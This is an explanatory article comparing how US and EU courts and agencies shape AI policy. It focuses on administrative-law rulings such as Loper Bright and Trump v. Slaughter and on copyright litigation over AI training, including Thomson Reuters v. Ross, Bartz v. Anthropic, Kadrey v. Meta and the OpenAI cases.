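# Courts and Agencies as Makers of AI Policy in the United States and the European Union

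## How courts and agencies make rules for AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the set of rules about what the makers and users of AI systems may do. These rules cover, for example, which books a company may copy to train a model, whose personal data it may collect, how an employer may use software to screen applicants, and who pays when a chatbot does harm. Legislatures write some of the rules. In both the United States and the European Union, much of the rest comes from courts, which decide disputes between specific parties, and from agencies, the specialised public bodies that carry out and enforce statutes.

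US lawmakers introduced 1,080 AI-related bills in 2025, but most did not become law, according to Chelle and Ahmad (2026) in *AI Regulation Report*. Judges have therefore mostly applied older law on copyright, negligence and discrimination. The EU has a general AI statute, the AI Act of 2024, but courts and agencies still have to interpret and enforce it.

De facto policy is any rule that firms follow in practice, whether or not a legislature wrote it. Courts make such policy through adjudication, which means deciding particular disputes. Agencies adjudicate too, but they can also issue general rules that bind everyone in a field, which is called rulemaking. The law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman regards AI lawsuits as a form of regulation already under way, and Assunção (2025) came to a similar view in *Beyond Regulation* after classifying hundreds of rulings from around the world.

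Courts and agencies can be compared on four criteria that fit the AI cases well. Speed is how long it takes, after a disputed practice appears, to produce a rule on it that firms can rely on. Consistency is the degree to which similar cases get similar answers across courts, countries and years. Technical knowledge is how well decision-makers understand the system in front of them. Capture is the degree to which a public decision-maker is swayed towards the interests of those it should govern, or of those with the most to spend.

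Private trackers of AI disputes count different things. Assunção's data set, which held 500 cases from 39 countries and jurisdictions in May 2025, includes court judgments and administrative rulings in any case where AI played a material part. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much law is being made for AI companies. The largest group, 92 cases, concerned the legal profession, including one in which a Brazilian lawyer filed a petition with 43 precedents that a chatbot had invented. Another 56 concerned intellectual property, and 49 concerned governments' use of AI.

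Copyright suits alone are easier to track over time. *Latest World Map of Copyright Suits v. AI cos* (2026), from the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, listed 112 suits worldwide on 25 February 2026, 85 of them in the US. The map in the blog's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) showed 139 in the US by 31 August. The blog counts every complaint, even one that a court later merges with others, so there are fewer separate proceedings. The consulting firm J.S. Held tracks AI disputes of every kind, and its list had reached 468 by the third quarter of 2026, with 115 begun since January. Carolino (2026), in *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment*, reported the firm's finding that newer cases focus less on the data that went into a model and more on what the system did once a company put it to use.

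### How a lawsuit becomes a rule

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges that the defendant broke a particular law and describes how. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, filed one against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reported that a dozen similar cases went to a single judge, Sidney Stein in Manhattan, in April 2025, under a procedure that lets one court handle the early stages of suits from many places.

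A defendant usually begins by filing a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Many cases end here. When a judge lets a case continue, the judge normally explains why an old legal theory can apply to a new product, and other plaintiffs copy the theory. In 2025, for instance, a federal court in Florida let claims of negligence and failure to warn go ahead against Character Technologies, in a suit alleging that its chatbot had encouraged self-harm. A plaintiff who cannot wait for the end of a case may ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops the conduct in the meantime.

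Discovery comes next, and each side must hand over documents, data and testimony that bear on the dispute. In AI cases this can include extensive information about a company's systems. A magistrate judge, who manages much of the pre-trial work in a federal court, ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT user logs, including those that users had deleted. The Regulatory Review's *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation* describes the dispute that followed between people who thought the court had overstepped and people who thought it had acted where Congress and the agencies had not. In January 2026 Stein ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations, according to Edelson (2026), a law firm that sues AI companies. Judges without an engineering background also learn how a product works through discovery, though mostly from experts whom the two sides pay.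 Courts often keep the material under seal.

A judge can decide a case without a trial, by summary judgment, if the facts that matter are not in dispute. OpenAI won a defamation suit in Georgia this way in 2025. According to Chelle and Ahmad, the court ruled that nobody could reasonably have understood ChatGPT's mistaken output as a statement of fact, and that OpenAI had not been negligent. In the Manhattan litigation, the parties asked Stein in September 2026 for summary judgment on fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, based on four factors that judges weigh. On 6 November he approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs, which are written arguments from people and groups who are not parties to the case. Such briefs can give a judge knowledge that the parties lack, and they give any industry with a stake in the outcome a way to be heard, although good briefs cost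 money.

By then more than three years had passed since the Authors Guild's complaint, which is an ordinary delay. Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, built a database that tracks AI suits from the complaint onwards because anyone who waits for a published decision "might be a year or two behind", he said in GW Today's *A Database from GW Law Informs Users on Litigation Relating to AI* (2023).

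A trial judge's ruling binds only the parties. Binding precedent, which lower courts must follow, comes from appeals. The loser can appeal to a federal court of appeals, whose decision binds the trial courts in its region, or circuit. Courts elsewhere may find the decision persuasive but are free to ignore it. Only the Supreme Court can settle a point of federal law for the whole country, and it chooses which cases to hear. Each state's highest court is the final authority on that state's law, which governs most claims for injury.

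Fair use shows how long this can leave a question open. Three federal trial judges ruled on AI training in 2025 and reached different answers. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, described where the cases stood that July. In Delaware, a judge had found no fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, about a legal research tool, and had allowed an appeal before final judgment. The appeals court heard argument on 11 June. In California, one judge held that the AI company Anthropic's training was fair use but that its library of pirated books was not, and that case settled. A second California judge thought training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had argued their case poorly. Delaware, California and Manhattan are in three different circuits, so the appeals court's decision in *Ross* cannot bind Stein.

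Most civil suits never reach an appeal, because the parties settle. A settlement is a contract in which the defendant pays, changes a product or buys a licence, and the plaintiff drops the claim. It sets no precedent, since no court has decided the legal question, but it may still change conduct if other companies learn the terms and act on them. A judge must approve a class-action settlement, and its terms go on the public record, but two private parties can keep theirs secret. In one of the leading wrongful-death suits against a generative AI company, the two sides told the court only that they had agreed in principle, according to White & Case's *AI meets the gavel*.

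### How an agency makes a rule

Congress passes a law in general terms and gives an agency the power to fill in the details and enforce it. The most important agency for AI companies is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) noted that the FTC administers more than 80 statutes and can issue binding rules, investigate businesses, try cases in-house and sue in federal court.

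The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets out the usual steps for making a rule. The agency publishes a proposed rule and its legal basis in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone may comment, commonly for 30 to 60 days. The agency must consider the comments and respond to the significant ones when it publishes the final rule and its reasons. The rule usually takes effect at least 30 days later and binds every firm it covers, including those that didn't know about the proposal. The agency must follow the same steps to repeal it. The process often takes more than a year. The FTC's consumer-protection rules can take much longer because Congress added hearings and other requirements for them in 1975.

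Guidance is an agency's published view of what the law requires. Agencies can issue it much more quickly than a rule because they generally do not have to invite comments first, and they can withdraw it in a day. Guidance is not binding as a rule is, but companies tend to follow it because it shows them where investigators are likely to look.

Agencies also make policy one company at a time. An investigation begins with demands for documents and testimony. If the staff find a breach, the agency can bring a case, but it often negotiates a consent order instead. The company accepts conditions, usually without admitting fault. FTC orders commonly run for 20 years. The length matters because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act but can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of an order. Lawyers for other companies read the published orders and advise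 their clients accordingly. Some agencies get a similar result through the courts. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, sued the company iTutorGroup over its hiring software and obtained a payment and mandatory reforms.

A company that objects to a rule or penalty can take the agency to court. The judge asks whether the agency had the authority it claimed, followed the required steps and gave sound reasons. The U.S. Supreme Court has recently made major changes to how judges decide the question of authority.

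### Loper Bright and the meaning of statutes

For forty years, American judges deferred to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes. The practice was named after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 case about air pollution. A judge first asked whether Congress had spoken directly to the question. If it had, the judge applied what Congress had said. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if the judge would have read it differently. Federal courts cited *Chevron* in over 18,000 opinions, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

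In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over a fisheries rule, the U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which the reviewing court decides "all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that even an unclear statute has a best reading and that judges must find it.

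Even without *Chevron* deference, judges may give weight to an agency's view, especially when the agency has been thorough and consistent and the view rests on facts within its expertise. They must still defer to agencies on findings of fact and choices of policy. Where Congress has expressly given an agency discretion, judges enforce the limits of that discretion and leave the choices within them to the agency. Earlier judgments that relied on *Chevron* also stand.

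The justices divided mainly over expertise. The government had argued that agencies know their subjects better than judges do. Roberts answered that many ambiguities are not technical, and that when they are, the court can learn from the agency's experience. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought the gaps in regulatory statutes often call for scientific or policy judgment that courts lack. At oral argument she had used AI as an example, suggesting that Congress could not foresee everything a future AI statute would have to cover and would want people who knew the field to fill in the rest.

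Kagan's example was a future statute, but the decision has a more immediate effect on old ones. Few federal laws mention AI, so an agency that wants to act must usually apply words like "unfair" or "discriminate" to products that Congress did not have in mind when it wrote the law. Since 2024, courts have given the agency's reading of those words only as much weight as its reasons deserve, so a company that can afford to litigate has a better chance of overturning it.

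### Trump v. Slaughter and control of the agencies

Congress created the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners on staggered seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". When President Franklin Roosevelt fired one without citing any of these causes, the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), reasoning that the FTC's work was mostly judicial and legislative. Congress set up many other agencies with similar protections against removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* describes how later decisions narrowed the ruling well before the Court abandoned it.

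In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the trial court. The Supreme Court put that judgment on hold, took the case before the appeals court had decided it, and on 29 June 2026 ruled against her 6 to 3. Roberts, again writing for the Court, reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that an agency uses that power when it makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues in the government's name. He concluded that the president must therefore be free to remove the people who run it.

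Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on the 1935 decision when it designed its agencies. Roberts did not consider this a reason to keep the decision, and added that commissioners who are free of the president often just become more subservient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the three dissenters that the majority "rewinds the clock nearly 150 years".

The Court did not decide whether its ruling applies to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but the ruling appears to cover most other agencies. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that it almost certainly reaches the Consumer Product Safety Commission, among others. It probably also reaches the EEOC. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that Trump had also fired Democratic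 members of the bodies that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products.

These agencies kept all their powers. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion that they can still make rules and judge cases, but that the president now controls this authority. Gibson Dunn, another law firm, expects in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) that policy will swing more from one administration to the next and that the White House will have more say in the FTC's consumer-protection work. Guidance and enforcement priorities will probably change most, because a new chair can drop them at once, while undoing a final rule takes another round of notice and comment. The effect on capture is harder to predict, because a commissioner whom the president can fire is less free both to do industry a favour that the White House dislikes and to refuse one that it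 wants.

### The European Union's counterparts

European law, by contrast, requires regulators to be independent, at least for privacy. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), every member state must have a data protection authority, a national regulator that enforces the regulation without instructions from the government. These authorities investigate companies, order changes and impose fines, and companies can challenge their decisions in national courts. A single chatbot may have users in all 27 member states. In cross-border cases, the GDPR's one-stop shop rule gives the lead to the authority of the country where the firm has its main EU establishment.

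The European Commission, the EU's executive, is the closest EU counterpart to an American federal agency, though the resemblance is loose. The Commission proposes laws, which the European Parliament and the member governments then amend and adopt. It enforces some laws itself, notably on competition, and the AI Act makes it responsible for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms can build into many products. It adopts detailed implementing measures where a law allows, and it publishes guidelines that, like American guidance, do not bind the courts. A company can challenge a Commission fine in the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law only.

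Private suits begin in national courts. In February 2026, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026) listed AI cases in Munich, Hamburg, Paris and Amsterdam. Regulations such as the GDPR and the AI Act apply directly throughout the EU, but member states must write directives, which include the main copyright rules, into their own law, so the text courts apply can differ between countries. Most continental countries also lack binding precedent of the American sort. Lower courts generally follow their own country's highest court, and a Munich judgment does not bind French courts. Appeals within one country also take time. Hamburg's higher regional court decided *Kneschke v. LAION*, a photographer's suit over a data set for training AI, in December 2025, and Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* lists a further appeal.

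Preliminary rulings, in which the Court of Justice answers questions of EU law from national courts, keep these courts roughly consistent. Any national judge who needs an answer to decide a case may pause it and send written questions to Luxembourg. The parties can ask for a referral but cannot require one. A court whose judgments cannot be appealed must refer the question unless the Court of Justice has already answered it or the answer is obvious. The parties, the member governments and the Commission may then submit written observations. Outside groups have no general right to do so, so a case cannot draw anything like the 56 briefs filed in Manhattan. One of the Court's advocates general may publish an opinion, which the judges often follow but are free to reject.

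The Court of Justice answers the questions, and the national judge applies the answers to the facts and decides who wins. The answers bind that judge, and courts across the EU treat them as settling the point. If the question is whether an EU law is valid, only the Court of Justice may strike the law down.

A preliminary reference to the EU's Court of Justice takes about a year and a half on average, on top of the time the case spends in the national courts. But it lets a first-instance judge anywhere in the EU put a question directly to the Union's highest court, whereas an American trial judge's view of fair use has to pass through a court of appeals, and perhaps the Supreme Court, before it binds anyone else. *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about chatbot answers, reached the Court of Justice this way.

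## Training on copyrighted works in the United States

Generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, came into wide use in 2022. In the United States, it raised the questions of whether anyone can own the copyright in what the software produces and whether a company may copy protected books, articles and pictures to train it. The US Copyright Office answered the ownership question with guidance in March 2023, and the courts have not overturned its answer. Congress has not passed a law on training, the Office can only give an opinion, and judges have disagreed.

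The Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress, could move quickly on ownership because it runs the registration system. American authors must apply to register a work before they can sue over it, and an examiner decides whether each application covers something that copyright protects. But nobody has to apply to the Office before training a model. If a copyright owner sues, the defendant can raise fair use as a defence, and a judge or jury decides whether to accept it.

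### Copyright in what AI produces

The Office had been working towards its answer since 2018, when the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his own program as its author. The Office refused because no human had made the picture. In early 2023 it withdrew part of a registration for *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book. Its author, Kristina Kashtanova, kept the copyright in the text and the arrangement of the pages, but not in the individual images, which the image generator Midjourney had produced.

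The March 2023 guidance turned these decisions into a general policy. Applicants must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial, and copyright covers only what a person contributed, such as text the applicant wrote or the way the applicant selected, arranged or altered the machine's output. The Office published the guidance less than four months after the release of ChatGPT, and it took effect on publication, without a round of public comment.

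Thaler meanwhile sued Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office as Register of Copyrights. He lost before a trial judge in Washington in August 2023 and on appeal in March 2025. The appeals court in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* based its decision on the text of the Copyright Act, not on the Office's expertise. It found provisions that make sense only for a human author, such as the one that makes copyright in a person's work last for the author's life plus 70 years. In March 2026, the Supreme Court refused to review the case.

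Thaler had insisted that the machine was the only author, so the courts never had to decide how much a person must contribute. The Office said in January 2025 that typing prompts does not usually give a user enough control over the result. The artist Jason Allen has challenged this view in a federal court in Colorado, over a prize-winning picture that took him at least 624 prompts. In the meantime, the Office has made de facto policy almost alone, because companies that want to own what they publish have good reason to keep a person involved and to record what that person did.

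### The four fair use factors

Congress wrote fair use into the Copyright Act in 1976, after judges had developed it over more than a century. A judge considers the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copied work; how much of it the defendant took; and the effect on the work's value or potential market. Judges weigh the four factors together, without a fixed formula.

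When judges discuss purpose, they mostly ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it gives the work a new purpose or character. Google's scanning of whole libraries passed this test in 2015 because a search index helps people find books and does not let them read one for free. The Supreme Court made the test harder to pass in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Warhol had turned a photograph of the musician Prince into a silkscreen portrait, and his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The photographer also licensed her pictures to magazines, so Warhol's new style did little to make the use transformative.

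AI companies generally copy works in full. They download or scan the text and use it to adjust a model's numerical settings so that the model better predicts the next word. Users do not see these copies, although a model can sometimes reproduce passages from them. The companies compare the process to learning, while copyright owners regard it as unpaid copying for a commercial product that competes with them.

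Training might also hurt the market for a work in several ways. Readers might take passages from a chatbot instead of buying the book. Copyright owners might lose the fees they could have charged for a training licence. Or users might flood the market with AI-generated works that copy no particular book but compete with all of them, which judges call market dilution. Judges broadly agree that the first kind of harm counts but disagree about the other two.

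### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first of these cases to reach an appeals court concerned a legal search engine. Westlaw, the legal research service of Thomson Reuters, adds headnotes to court opinions. Each headnote briefly summarizes a legal point and links to the passage it comes from. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence to build a competitor. A lawyer would type a question in ordinary language, and Ross's software would return relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which are not protected by copyright.

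Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write material for teaching the software which passages answered which questions. LegalEase produced about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters built questions from thousands of Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross closed its service the next year and blamed the cost of the suit.

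In September 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily in the Delaware trial court, left most of the case to a jury. The jury's questions included fair use and whether the headnotes qualified for copyright, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Bibas thought Ross's copying might be transformative if the software had studied the language of the headnotes only to learn how to find passages. According to Morrison Foerster's *Reuters v. ROSS*, he declined to "overread" the Warhol decision and found a closer match in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). In that case, the Supreme Court allowed Google to copy part of the Java programming interface.

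The trial was due in August 2024. Bibas later wrote that he studied the material more closely as the date approached, and he then asked both sides to renew their motions for summary judgment. On 11 February 2025, in an opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, he reversed himself and ruled that Ross had not made fair use of the headnotes. He now thought the software precedents did not help Ross, because the companies in those cases had needed to copy code to make their programs work.

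Klehr Harrison's *In a First of Its Kind Ruling, a Delaware Federal Court Rejects* reports that Judge Bibas treated market effect as the most important fair use factor and purpose as the next, and found that both favoured Thomson Reuters. The nature of the work and the amount copied favoured Ross. On the amount, the law firm Finnegan explains that Bibas looked at how much of the original reached the public, and Ross's users never saw a headnote. He found harm to both the market for legal research services and the market for AI training data (Ballard Spahr, 2025). The finding about training data mattered beyond this case because it meant that harm to a licensing market could count against fair use even if that market hardly existed yet.

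Bibas also changed his mind on originality, deciding that an editor's choice of which words to take from an opinion is creative enough for copyright, even if the editor copies them exactly. His ruling covered 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes in dispute and left the rest for trial, according to the ABA Journal. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, pointed to Bibas's warning that the case involved only non-generative AI.

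A losing party normally cannot appeal until the case ends. Bibas allowed an early appeal because he considered both originality and fair use "hard under existing precedent" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal*, 2026). The appeal went to the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists ten amicus briefs for Ross and twelve for Thomson Reuters. Disney, Sony Pictures and the record industry's trade association had no obvious interest in legal headnotes, but they filed for Thomson Reuters, presumably because they expected the ruling to affect their own disputes with AI companies.

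Ross's strongest support was a decision the Third Circuit had issued in April 2026. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the court had found that UpCodes, a website that republished technical standards word for word, probably made fair use of them, because building codes had adopted the standards and the site was telling people what the law was. At the hearing on 11 June 2026, Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, asked for a quick reversal based on that decision. But according to the Third Circuit's *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument* (2026), Davies agreed that Ross competed directly with Westlaw and that the two products were "at some level" the same to someone looking for a case. In answer to Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, he also agreed that Ross could have written its questions from the opinions themselves.

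These concessions are close to the grounds on which Ross lost. On 29 September the panel affirmed the 2025 ruling. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) described the dispute in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters by using its material for a highly similar purpose.

According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the judges accepted that using headnotes inside a training process was arguably a little different from showing them to lawyers, but they looked at what the training was for. Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find the law, so Ross's use was "minimally transformative, at best". The judges distinguished Google's book scanning because it could lead a reader to buy a book, whereas Ross wanted customers to leave Westlaw. They also distinguished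 the software cases. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," they wrote, and Ross had used the headnotes to save time when it had millions of free opinions to work from.

The panel was harder than Bibas had been about the amount Ross had copied. Ross had taken only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the judges asked whether it had taken more than it needed, and it had needed none. They also treated each headnote as a complete work. The mostly factual nature of the headnotes still helped Ross slightly. Market effect counted against Ross because it was building a substitute for Westlaw.

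Montgomery-Reeves limited the ruling in several ways. She noted that Ross's AI was not generative and would only return passages from existing opinions. The panel did not decide whether a headnote that copies a judge's words exactly can be copyrighted, since none of the 2,243 headnotes did so. Some accounts read the decision much more broadly, including Mills (2026), who reported in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that training is no longer fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The panel's own summary of its holding is narrower and relies on direct competition and similar purpose.

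Lawyers expect the ruling's reasoning to be tested in other AI suits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, welcomed the ruling, and Madigan (2026) argued for it in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, which had filed a brief for Ross, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

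The panel's approach to purpose is the part of its reasoning most likely to trouble chatbot makers. If judges look past the training to the finished product, a chatbot that answers questions about the news starts to look like a competitor to newspapers, while one that writes computer code does not. The point about necessity may help copyright owners less, because Ross had a free alternative, and a company that trains a general model on much of the public web can argue that it had none.

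Many large technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, so copyright owners can sue them in a court bound by the decision. Ross has asked all the active judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The panel's decision remains the law in the circuit unless they agree to rehear the case.

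### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

In June 2025, William Alsup and Vince Chhabria, judges of the same federal court in San Francisco, ruled two days apart on suits by authors whose books AI companies had used to train large language models, the generative AI behind chatbots.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Alsup considered each use of the books separately. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. Alsup found this to be fair use because the company had only changed the books' format. He also found that training its model, Claude, was fair use and "exceedingly transformative". The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent library, including books it might never train on. Alsup ruled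 that building this library was not fair use and ordered a trial on it.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta over its Llama model. Meta too had downloaded books from pirate libraries, but Chhabria did not treat the downloads as a separate use because Meta had made them to train Llama. He agreed that training was highly transformative and thought Meta had taken no more than it reasonably needed. Experts could not get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books.

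Both judges also refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm, because they found the argument circular. An owner can always claim to have lost the fee it would have charged for the use in dispute, so every use would count as harmful and the factor would mean nothing. Four months earlier, Bibas had taken the opposite view and counted harm to the potential market for training data.

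Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about dilution. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* feared that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing works, and said that copyright law does not protect authors from such competition. Chhabria considered the comparison inapt because one person with a language model, unlike a schoolchild, can produce countless books in a fraction of the time a writer needs. He thought the effect would vary with the kind of work. Machine-written mysteries would probably not reduce Agatha Christie's sales, but they might keep a new writer from getting noticed.

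Chhabria suggested that dilution would often make training illegal. But the thirteen authors who sued had barely raised the argument and offered no meaningful evidence for it, so he ruled for Meta. He stressed that the ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general. Because the suit was not a class action, the ruling affected only those authors.

The table shows whether each judge or panel thought a factor weighed for or against fair use. For *Bartz* it covers only training.

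| Factor | *Ross*, trial court (2025) | *Ross*, appeal (2026) | *Bartz* (2025) | *Kadrey* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Against | Against | For | For |
| Nature of the work | For | Slightly for | Against | Against |
| Amount | For | Against | For | For |
| Market effect | Against | Against | For | For, on the evidence offered |
| Result | Not fair use | Not fair use | Fair use | Fair use |

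The two California cases had the same result, but the judges reasoned differently about competition from AI-generated books. If the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had brought sales data showing that such books were displacing their own, Chhabria might well have ruled for them, although the data would have made no difference under Alsup's reasoning.

### The Bartz settlement

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library, and in July 2025 he allowed the authors to sue on behalf of a large class of copyright owners. American law lets a court award damages for each infringed work without proof of loss. The normal minimum is $750 per work, and the maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000. With nearly half a million works in the class, the company could have owed many billions of dollars. It agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement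 in July 2026, according to Mills.

The sum comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, before lawyers' fees. It covers only books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries and that the copyright owners had registered in time. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files.

The settlement did not change the law on training. Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on that question, and his ruling remains the opinion of one trial judge. Anthropic bought no licence for future training, and the authors kept any claims about Claude's output. The settlement also ended the possibility that the federal appeals court for California would review Alsup's rulings on training and piracy.

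The $1.5 billion is a benchmark for piracy, although Mills describes it as one for developers that train on unlicensed material. A company that had bought and scanned a copy of every book would have owed nothing under Alsup's ruling. Some plaintiffs have since concentrated on how companies obtain works. Canadian news publishers who sued Anthropic in October 2026 alleged, among other things, that it had bypassed technical protections, which is a separate wrong under US copyright law.

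### The OpenAI litigation

The biggest test of fair use for generative AI is *In re OpenAI*, the group of suits before Judge Stein in Manhattan that includes *New York Times v. OpenAI*. The Times accuses OpenAI of copying millions of its articles without permission to build ChatGPT. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the number of works that publishers are asserting at 10.8 million. At $750 per work, damages would be $8.1 billion. The total could be far lower, because the law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, and OpenAI lists two orders from 2026 that narrowed the claims.

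Because Stein sits in New York, he must follow Second Circuit precedents, which help both sides. That court approved Google's book scanning in 2015. But in 1994 it counted publishers' lost licence fees against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, because a workable system for selling such licences already existed. Stein may therefore have to consider whether a workable market for training licences exists, a question Alsup and Chhabria thought irrelevant.

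Many amicus briefs address this issue. Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that robust licensing markets for AI training exist and that harm to them counts. Sag (2026) replies that a licence may only pay for access or avoid a lawsuit, and so does not establish a wider market. Sag also thinks that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. That seems right for the open web, where millions of people own the text, but a few large publishers control much of the material in the Manhattan suits and have shown that they can sell licences.

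Sag calls dilution a speculative, collective harm that fits badly with individual rights. This is a real difficulty, because copyright gives each author a claim over the copying of a particular work, and removing one book from the training data would hardly change what a model can write. Chhabria would answer that the harm comes from copying millions of books at once, and that rejecting each author's claim because one book makes little difference would give the most protection to those who copy the most.

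The briefs also differ over pirated books, as Alsup and Chhabria did. Copyright Alliance argues that a defendant's knowing use of pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use. Sag argues that OpenAI's use of "unsavory sources" is relevant only to market effect and that Stein should not judge it as a separate use.

According to Hendrix, the plaintiffs' supporters include publishers, the record industry, unions of actors and screenwriters, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Library associations, technology trade groups, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the image generator Midjourney support OpenAI and Microsoft. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI published excerpts from 20 of the briefs and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". It quoted none of the briefs supporting the plaintiffs, but it did quote Sag, whom Hendrix lists as supporting neither party.

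The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and also supports neither party, told Stein that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers probably was not. Such a ruling would not affect the models but would make AI companies negotiate with publishers over live search, where readers who get an article's content from a chatbot have less reason to visit the newspaper's site.

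As of mid-November 2026, Stein had not ruled on fair use, but Hendrix expected him to take up the question soon. The losing side can appeal to the Second Circuit, which will add more time, and OpenAI can keep selling its models while it waits. If the Second Circuit then disagrees with the Third, the Supreme Court will have a stronger reason to take a case.

### The federal government's positions

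Federal officials have given conflicting advice on training. On 9 May 2025 the Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of a report on the subject. The Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It said that using huge collections of copyrighted works commercially to produce competing material went beyond the established limits of fair use, especially when the works were accessed illegally. It also accepted market dilution as a form of harm, nearly seven weeks before Chhabria did, and recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention.

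The White House dismissed Perlmutter the next day. It had already fired her superior, Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress. The dismissal email gave no reason, but Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the Library, said the timing was no coincidence. Perlmutter sued, and in September 2025 an appeals court allowed her to return to work while the case continued. The government asked the Supreme Court to undo that order, and the justices put off the request until they had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*.

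In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for AI legislation. The administration said it believed that training on copyrighted material was lawful, but it acknowledged that others disagreed and advised Congress to leave the matter to the courts. It also suggested that Congress consider ways for copyright owners to negotiate licences collectively without breaking antitrust law.

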